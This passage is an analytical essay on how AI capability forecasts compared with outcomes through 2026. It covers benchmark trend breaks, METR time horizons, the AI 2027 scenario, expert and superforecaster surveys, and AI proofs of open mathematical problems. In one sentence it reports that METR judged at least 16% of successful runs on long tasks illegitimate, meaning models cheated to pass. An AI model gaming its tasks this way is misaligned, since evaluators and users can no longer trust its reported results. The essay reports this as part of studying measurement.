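Someone who extended only the first two results might predict about 7% and be surprised by 25%, while someone who extended the next two would predict more than 100%, even though the underlying progress is the same throughout. Steepness also varies between tests. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of underlying progress on ARC-AGI but 35 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. At 14 points a year, that takes 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

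Todd, who scored 18 months of AI forecasts, admits to having treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when it is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. The doubling rule works only near the bottom of the curve. From 50%, the same step leads to about 67%.

Ten points near 150 on the index count as the same amount of progress as ten points near 130 only because the formula spaces them that way, and a different formula could turn a straight trend into a curved one. Hours do not have this weakness. There is also no known score at which an AI could do every job. The index can therefore measure whether progress has sped up, but it needs translating before it can be used to date a milestone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, found that capability scores predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon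 well, with an R² of 0.85. Translating the index into hours this way also carries over any faults in the time-horizon estimates.

### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI looked for a trend break, a lasting change in slope, among the 17 models that set a new record on the index, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. It tested 5,000 possible break dates and found that 8 April 2024 fit best, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 afterwards. Repeating the analysis on resampled data gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. The Bayes factor for a line with a break over a single straight one was 5.7, which is fairly strong but not overwhelming evidence.

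The likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train them partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that pass a check. The first one, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the supposed bend. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because Epoch AI required the two fitted lines to meet. If scores jumped that autumn, the fitted trend had to steepen earlier to reach the new level.

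Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later dropped that requirement. It tested eight kinds of curve on four measures, fitting each curve to early data and checking its predictions against later results. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best described the index, the time horizon and a set of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6.

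The agreement among the three measures is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems, because all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. The acceleration may be smaller in other fields.

Detecting the next acceleration promptly will be harder. When Ho and colleagues ran a detector on simulated data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Even if it caught every real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. That would raise a 10% probability of acceleration to about 23%. An alarm is still a useful reason to look more closely, which is how Ho and colleagues recommend using the detector.

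### Averaging an old slope with a new one

In early 2025, forecasters could see that progress had been faster for about a year but didn't know whether the faster pace would last. Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and now considers this a mistake because the faster trend continued.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the time horizon is equally likely to double every seven months or every four. After two years it will have grown about 11-fold in the first case and 64-fold in the second. Averaging the two slopes gives 26-fold, which matches neither case. A forecaster who must give a single number can defend 26, but a narrow range around it would assign little probability to the two outcomes the forecaster considers likely. Fitting one line to data from before and after a break also averages two slopes, even if the forecaster didn't intend to.

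Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes raising a forecast because the recent trend might be faster than the long-run one. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40, but within weeks considered this adjustment much too small.

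### When the tests run out

The measurement that changed Cotra's mind was very uncertain. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the uncertainty about AI's current capability amounted to more than 14 months of progress.

The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks that the model could not do, and a test cannot measure the upper limit of a model that passes nearly all of it. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The following month, METR's summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reported that running the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks had not established an upper bound. If a forecaster keeps using a test after models can pass nearly all of it, progress will seem to stop as scores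 approach 100%.

Longer tasks solve this problem, but timing people on them is expensive, and they give models more chances to cheat. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that when METR reviewed runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% illegitimate. *BRIDGE* (2026) criticises the method for requiring a separate human study for each benchmark, and proposes predicting human times from the models' results instead. That would be cheaper, but it would weaken the link to actual human work that makes the horizon easy to understand.

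### What an hour on the chart is worth

Extrapolating the time horizon also assumes that tasks that take humans longer are harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by estimating the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

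This weakens the interpretation of the early part of the trend more than it weakens the trend itself. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and when they plotted a direct estimate of ability instead of hours, the points almost coincided with METR's. Their more serious warning is that difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate for tasks of weeks or months, so the chart could flatten or steepen there even if the pace of research doesn't change.

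A more common objection is that the tasks are too tidy. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, a 2025 paper, points out that they can all be scored automatically, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. METR agrees that most jobs are messier. The agents it tested did worse on untidy tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running a set of checks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a first attempt to measure judgement directly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

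METR responds to the charge of narrowness by saying that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels. If this is right, a field where the horizon is a hundred times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years at four months per doubling. Models would then reach the same horizon later on untidy work, but not by very much. This argument depends on the slopes being similar, and the new judgement tasks don't have a slope to compare yet, because one poor result doesn't show how quickly models are improving.

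### A line that bends upward

The most disputed extrapolation of the time horizon belongs to *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. One of its supporting models gave substantial weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, all the later ones together with it take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10T

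With T = 4, the horizon goes from one hour to 167 in about 22 months instead of 30, and becomes infinite after 40.

The blogger titotal, a physicist, objected that this curve had little support in the data and did not match the past record well. Titotal also objected that the starting horizon hardly affects the forecast. In the formula, the total of 10T is the same for any starting horizon, so a model that can manage one second of work reaches an infinite horizon on the same day as one that can manage a week. The assumed shape of the curve largely determines the result, so the forecast is no longer an extrapolation in any useful sense.

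The forecasters accepted some of the technical criticisms but defended the upward bend. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, and ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity. If such an AI is possible, the line must bend at some point. They also argued that extending the horizon from one year to two requires fewer new skills than extending it from one day to two. These are good reasons to expect a bend eventually, but they don't show that it has begun or that 10% is the right figure, and the forecast date depends on both.

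The data do not yet show which kind of curve the trend follows. METR found that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which has the further problem of reaching infinity at a finite date. It also rejects an S-shaped curve, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and the early part of such a curve is almost no help in estimating where it will level off. Epoch AI later found that several accelerating curves did nearly as well as its two straight lines.

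Single results are even less decisive. In a thread begun by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a reader called GPT-5's 25 minutes at 80% success strong evidence against the superexponential line, which reached four hours at the end of 2025. By April 2026 the best model had reached three hours. That was later than the line in *AI 2027* projected but earlier than most other forecasters expected. One model arriving a few months early or late can't show which curve is right when the curves differ mainly in the years ahead.

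## How the forecasts compare with what happened by 2026

Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 contest produced the best-known case of forecasters underestimating AI. One of its benchmarks was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved about 7% of them, and the forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was about 13%. The actual score was about 50%, a level they had not expected until around 2025. Most of them were skilled general forecasters who did not work on AI, so specialists might have done better.

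### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity and related technologies. Some were experts in a relevant subject, and others were superforecasters, people selected for an excellent record in earlier tournaments. According to the institute's announcement of its accuracy report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 questions had known answers by mid-2025. A longer summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

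| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Result on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Result on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Better language models drove all four results, so multiplying the four probabilities would understate the chance of all of them happening. That chance still cannot exceed the probability of the least likely result, so the superforecasters' forecasts implied at most 2.3% for the combination and the experts' at most 8.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters much more so.

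Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts forecast that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Someone who assumed that every technology would advance quickly would have been more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

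Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. The institute points out that such rules suit many of the questions, which were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. On AI benchmarks, however, assuming no change would have been even less accurate than the superforecasters' predictions.

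The Olympiad result became less surprising as it approached. In March 2025, 21 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had given a median forecast of December 2025 for the question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024). Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold standard in July, with 35 points out of 42. The two dates are not exactly comparable, because the Metaculus question required a publicly available model, but the forecasters expected a similar result soon.

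### A more balanced record for 2025

Forecasts made only a year ahead did better. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people where AI would stand at the end of that year, and Epoch AI reviewed the survey. Many respondents also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The last column shows how many of these ranges did.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
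|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
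| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

The forecasters were well calibrated on the five benchmarks, at least for one year. Their medians were nearly exact on two, too low on two and too high on one. On average, about 81% of their ranges contained the result, almost exactly the share that should have. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its review, so the coverage for that row may be slightly off.

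The respondents were not a typical group. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those short timelines don't seem to explain the group's success. Respondents who expected the milestone after 2030 scored slightly better than the others, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Someone can expect test scores to rise quickly without believing that the tests are good evidence of whether machines can replace human workers.

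The FrontierMath forecast was also less accurate than it looks, because its overall median of 40% combined two errors that happened to cancel. While people were answering, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported that it had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast for the end of the year was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) overreacted more. Their median in February 2025 was 65.7%, with half of the probability between 52% and 78.5%, though only 15 people had taken part. The size of the reported jump also depended partly on who ran the test, since Epoch AI's own measurement of o3 was nearer 19%.

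The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Many respondents assumed that it would double or triple, as it had before. The survey's starting value was out of date, but even tripling the corrected value of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew about 4.8-fold. OpenAI also raised its rating of the risk that its models could help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons from medium to high. Respondents had given this only a 30% chance. They overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow, expecting about a fivefold increase when it grew by about half.

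### The expert panel falls behind

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared several of its forecasts with events up to October 2026.

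| Question | Typical forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030 (experts) | At least 33% almost at once |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
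| Share of work done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

On FrontierMath, the experts' forecasts were closer than those of the public, whose median for 2030 was a score of 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90% by 2030. Todd, who was among the most optimistic, forecast 97% for 2030 but only 32% by the end of 2026.

The programming forecast failed faster than any other long-range forecast in this set, though the evidence comes from very few problems. The panel gave its forecasts between 20 November and 20 December 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the experts' forecast for 2030 soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth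 almost seven percentage points, and five successes out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The previous best models had solved only one problem each but three different problems between them, so the advance in what AI could do was smaller than the jump in the best score. However, Todd puts the best result at the end of 2025 at 53%, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole miss.

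The time-horizon question was better designed for a comparison with trends. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the best horizon at 80% success as 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. About 8.4 months remained in the year. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours

by the end of December, which is exactly the experts' median. The superforecasters gave 3.5 hours and the public three. With a doubling every four months, the answer would be about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's own forecast of six. The experts may not have done this calculation, but their answer fits the long-run trend and not the faster one that had been visible for two years. METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

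In the last row of the table, the level of AI adoption also exceeded the forecasts, probably because forecasters were given a faulty starting point. The institute told panelists that AI assisted 2% of American working hours in late 2024. The researchers who had produced that figure later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Forecasters who said 4% for the end of 2025 therefore expected the share to double. Growth from 4.1% to 5.7% is an increase of only about 40%, so they may have overestimated the rate of growth even though their forecast of the level was too low.

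### Predictions that were too early

Prominent people have often erred in the opposite direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists eleven well-known public predictions. Of the five that had a verdict by September 2026, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 came true.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the oldest of the four failed forecasts in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Radiologists were not obsolete in 2021 and still are not. Hinton later explained that he had meant only the analysis of images and had been wrong about the timing. His error was partly the reverse of Rutherford's. He knew a great deal about how quickly neural networks were learning to recognise images, but much less about what else radiologists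 do or how hospitals decide to trust a machine.

Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. That had not happened by the deadline on any reading broad enough to justify the phrase. The milestone is badly defined, however, since models could already beat most people at some reasoning tests and still failed at ordinary office work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That also counts as a miss in the ledger. Amodei did not say clearly whether he meant Anthropic's code or everyone's, which makes a large difference because software companies adopted coding agents at very different speeds. The fourth miss was a suggestion by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025.

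A list of hits and misses counts a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true. Todd, who took lateness into account, found company leaders only slightly too optimistic and suggested that someone who had read "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have done well. This correction is useful for predictions about the next year or so, but it would not have made Hinton's prediction accurate, and nobody has shown that it works for predictions made five years ahead.

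The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded its own predictions since 2018 and counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. Its 53% success rate is impossible to judge because the predictions had no stated probabilities. The rate would be poor if the predicted outcomes were nearly certain, but very good if each had a one-in-four chance. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027, which has not yet come due, is also hard to judge because its wording is vague. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but considers it unlikely to come true and criticizes Anthropic for offering no intermediate predictions to check whether it is on track.

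### How fast events ran compared with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is most useful for its intermediate predictions. It describes developments every few months from mid-2025 until AI takes over its own research in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, but their median dates were later. Readers who treat the scenario as a median forecast will therefore judge it to be more wrong than its writers would.

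The AI Futures Project measures the speed of events as a fraction of the scenario's. At 75% of its pace, something that the scenario places 24 months after publication would happen after 24/0.75 = 32 months. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. The components varied widely:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain.
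- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.
- The time horizon at 80% success grew at 104% of the pace of a central run of the group's 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace on the chart that accompanied the scenario, which contained an error.

Giving equal weight to each of the 15 individual predictions raises the mean from about 65% to 75%, but the group preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 concern computing power. The mean was also pulled down by a low score for the estimate of how much AI speeds up software research. In a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers explained that this score came mostly from a change of mind about the starting level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecasters think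 AI makes research 1.2 times as fast and expect this to reach 1.5. A year later they estimate 1.25, and also decide that the true starting value was only 1.05. The gain is 0.05 out of 0.3, or 17% of the expected pace, when measured from the original starting value, but 0.2 out of 0.3, or 67%, when measured from the corrected one.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated a pace of 70–90%. Part of the rise may have come from dropping some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks. The group also reported clear errors in its political predictions. The Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described for mid-2026. The scenario's largest numerical error was on public attention to AI, which had not risen at all on a survey measure. The predicted gap of about six months between the best Chinese and American models was close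 to the measured seven.

In November, it became harder to tell whether the scenario was too fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from new METR estimates that AI's contribution to the speed of AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the probability of an effect that large had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model, and in February a similar measure had been among those furthest behind the scenario. Either AI's contribution grew very quickly during the year or the earlier estimates were poor. Either way, a single percentage for the scenario's accuracy hides this contribution, which matters most for what happens next.

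### Growth and jobs

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by 2026. Todd, who forecast large gains in AI's abilities, also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal. It is common to expect both. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with a record of accuracy and the public about the United States. The median member of every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual economic growth of only 2.5%, compared with 2.0% in a typical official or private forecast.

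AI already contributes to US economic growth, mainly through spending. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates that AI spending added 0.4 percentage points to GDP growth in 2025. Murphy and colleagues cite a higher estimate from the economist Jason Furman, who attributed roughly half of growth in the first half of that year to the AI boom. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not using it makes anyone more productive, so neither estimate contradicts the forecasters who expected that AI would not transform the economy.

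The effect on total employment also remained small, though particular groups may have been affected more. Murphy and colleagues mention evidence of a significant fall in hiring for entry-level jobs that AI can partly do. At 15 leading technology companies, people with at most a year's experience made up 7% of new hires in late 2025, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some LEAP panelists attributed the low share to AI and others to the wider economy.

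AI companies' revenue can grow fast while their effect on the economy stays small. Two young companies together have annualised revenue of $100 billion, far more than forecasters expected. Even *AI 2027* put the largest AI company's revenue at only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But $100 billion is only about a third of 1% of the roughly $30 trillion American economy, and some of the revenue comes from abroad.

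Overall, AI did better on tests and sold better than most forecasters expected, while economic growth and employment stayed close to their usual trends, as forecasters had predicted. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with electricity so far. The economic forecasts were accurate, but this is weak evidence of skill, because anyone who assumed no change would have done just as well. Their accuracy so far also does not show whether the same people's forecasts of large effects by 2040 are right.

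### Why the scores lean toward underestimates

Some of the apparent underestimation comes from judging long-range forecasts too early. A forecast that AI will score 75% by 2030 can prove too low in 2026, but it can't prove too high until 2030. If a perfectly calibrated panel gives a median date of 2030 for each of ten milestones, and two arrive by the end of 2026, a scorekeeper who counts only settled cases will record two underestimates and no overestimates. The same bias could affect assessments of the LEAP forecasts of FrontierMath and hard programming problems for 2030. It could also affect the Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament, which asked for a year and could be settled by 2025 only because the event had happened.

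The bias works the other way for confident predictions with short deadlines, such as Musk's, which can fail as soon as the deadline passes. The ledger also deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, and forecasts of modest progress rarely get attention. Its one success in five is therefore weak evidence of how often company leaders are right in general.

The fairest way to test forecasts is to choose questions with fixed deadlines before anyone knows the answers, then score all of them. The AI Digest survey comes closest to this, and its benchmark forecasts were not consistently too high or too low. LEAP's time-horizon forecast for the end of 2026 was too low. The results may differ because of the people asked, the year or the choice of tests, and two surveys are too few to tell which. Benchmark designers also choose problems that current models fail, so scores have much more room to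 rise than to fall. The questions therefore cover the areas where a surprise is most likely to be upward, although this alone does not make forecasts too low.

The upward surprises also share a cause, since reasoning models raised all of these scores and better programming agents brought in much of the new revenue. One could read most of the record since 2022 as a single surprise, the 2024 change in trend, counted many times. That reading explains why forecasts from 2022 were too low and why those from early 2025, after the first reasoning models, were much better. It does not explain why the LEAP panel's forecasts were still too low in late 2025 and April 2026, when the faster trend was public knowledge. It is also harder to explain this way why forecasts about unsolved mathematical problems missed by decades.

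A good short-term record may not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

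## Open mathematical problems as a test of expert judgement

Forecasts of AI test scores mostly missed by months or a few years, but forecasts of when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics missed by decades. Such problems are a good test of expert priors because each has an exact statement that people can't easily reinterpret afterwards, and because specialists have spent careers judging how hard the problems are.

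The best-known list dates from 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one of these Millennium Prize Problems, the Poincaré conjecture.

### What people expected

VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that the 27-year estimate in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which implied a date of about 2050, was for long-standing problems of this rank. According to Todd, the median answer in December 2024 was about 2054. The expected date had moved slightly later even though models had improved considerably in between.

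In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts an easier question, the probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one. The median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd, who was more optimistic than most panelists about mathematical tests, gave only 7% by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

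In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave AI a 38% chance of solving the next Millennium problem, in response to the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). Their median date for a resolution of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, was then December 2059. The forecast date moved to the 2040s by July 2026 and to 2035 by mid-November, days before the proof appeared.

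Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, traces the 2035 figure to a Metaculus question about when anyone, human or machine, would resolve the hypothesis. The figure is a little unfair to the forecasters because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, many of them do not keep their answers up to date. Those paying attention probably forecast a somewhat earlier date, though not one close to 2026.

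Other forecasters did no better at short range. Terence Tao, one of the most eminent living mathematicians, speculated in October 2026 that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, also reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, although AI had already solved one. When asked how likely it was that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved within 40 days, Anthropic's Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

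A few people were closer. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with predicting in July 2025 that progress would be rapid, a prediction that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". The mathematician Daniel Litt changed his mind before the main results arrived. In March 2025 he gave three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. By early 2026 he expected to lose the bet.

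### The historical rate

Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, supplies a base rate. AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when people had posed and resolved them. Averaging the waits for the solved ones would leave out the slowest cases, because those are still open. The study therefore used the Kaplan–Meier method, which takes the conjectures that reached each age unsolved and calculates what share of them fell at that age. The share still open after t years was close to

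2^(−t/117)

so half of the conjectures fall within 117 years. The yearly chance is 1 − 2^(−1/117), or about one in 170, the rate that Davidson used. On this curve a conjecture's age makes no difference, and one that has stood for 150 years is as likely to fall next year as one posed last week.

Bergal warns of several biases. People may be more likely to remember old conjectures that have been solved, which would make the time to a solution look shorter. They may also remember hard conjectures more readily than easy ones, which would make it look longer. Ignoring these biases, the rate gives a chance of 1 − 2^(−6t/117) that someone solves at least one of the six remaining Millennium problems within t years. The table counts t from September 2025.

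| By the end of | Historical rate, any solver | LEAP experts, AI solving or substantially helping |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 10% |
| 2030 | 17% | 20% |
| 2040 | 42% | 60% |

The panel's forecast for AI up to 2030 was barely above the rate at which mathematicians had been solving problems without it. Someone could arrive at the panel's numbers by assuming that mathematicians would keep solving problems at the same pace but use AI to do it, though the panelists may never have made this calculation.

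### From May to November 2026

The first prominent result came on 20 May. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Well-chosen grids give slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε above zero the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding an infinite family of arrangements that beats the grids by a fixed power of n. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, the model did this during the company's usual evaluation of it.

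In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions, as Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports. The conjecture, from 1939, holds that if a polynomial map stretches volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. In August OpenAI announced ten major results from an early version of its model Astra.

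OpenAI announced on 8 September that its agents had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) gives an estimated cost of at least $10 million for computing and electricity.

The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were solved in full and another 27% in special cases. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The average result took about three hours of computing.

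One of the October papers, on the zeta function, took much more. The function's zeros determine how the primes are spaced. Mathematicians knew that the nontrivial zeros lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that their real parts all equal 1/2. The paper proved that none has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip. Nobody had previously excluded a strip of any fixed width.

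On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased Claude model. Three days later, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s that computer scientists regard as a warm-up for the P versus NP question. OpenAI released its own proof within hours (Herbst, 2026, *167 Years, Then a Week*).

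At the historical rate, the chance that two or more of the six Millennium problems would be solved in a single year was about one in 2,000. The October results also far exceeded that rate. At that rate, mathematicians would need about ten years to solve as many of the 4,000 problems as OpenAI's model solved completely. This second comparison is only approximate because many of the 4,000 were less famous than the conjectures in Bergal's data.

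### Old problems with few people working on them

The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, but few people were working on it before the proof, according to Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*. Mathematicians avoided it because someone who works directly on such a problem can easily spend years without a publishable result. Alpöge writes that as a student he secretly planned to work on the hypothesis, but only after waiting decades.

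Less famous problems can receive even less attention. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of the hundreds of problems that Erdős posed. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some of these had been solved years earlier, but the list had not been updated. An expert who judged the difficulty of those problems by their age would have included years after they were solved.

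Neglect explains the October results better than it explains why the Riemann hypothesis went unproved for so long. Some of the best number theorists of the twentieth century tried to prove it, and the first version of Alpöge's proof was enormous. The problem was hard as well as neglected, and no one could tell from its age how much difficulty and neglect had each delayed a proof.

### Looking for a proof of something false

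Mathematicians who believe a conjecture mostly try to prove it. If it is false, those attempts all fail, which makes the problem look harder than it is. This happened with the unit-distance conjecture, which was false even though the consensus had been that Erdős was right. Suppose, for illustration, that mathematicians put 95% of their effort into proving it. Eighty years of work would then have included only four years' worth of searching for a counterexample. An outsider without a strong opinion might have done better by dividing the effort equally.

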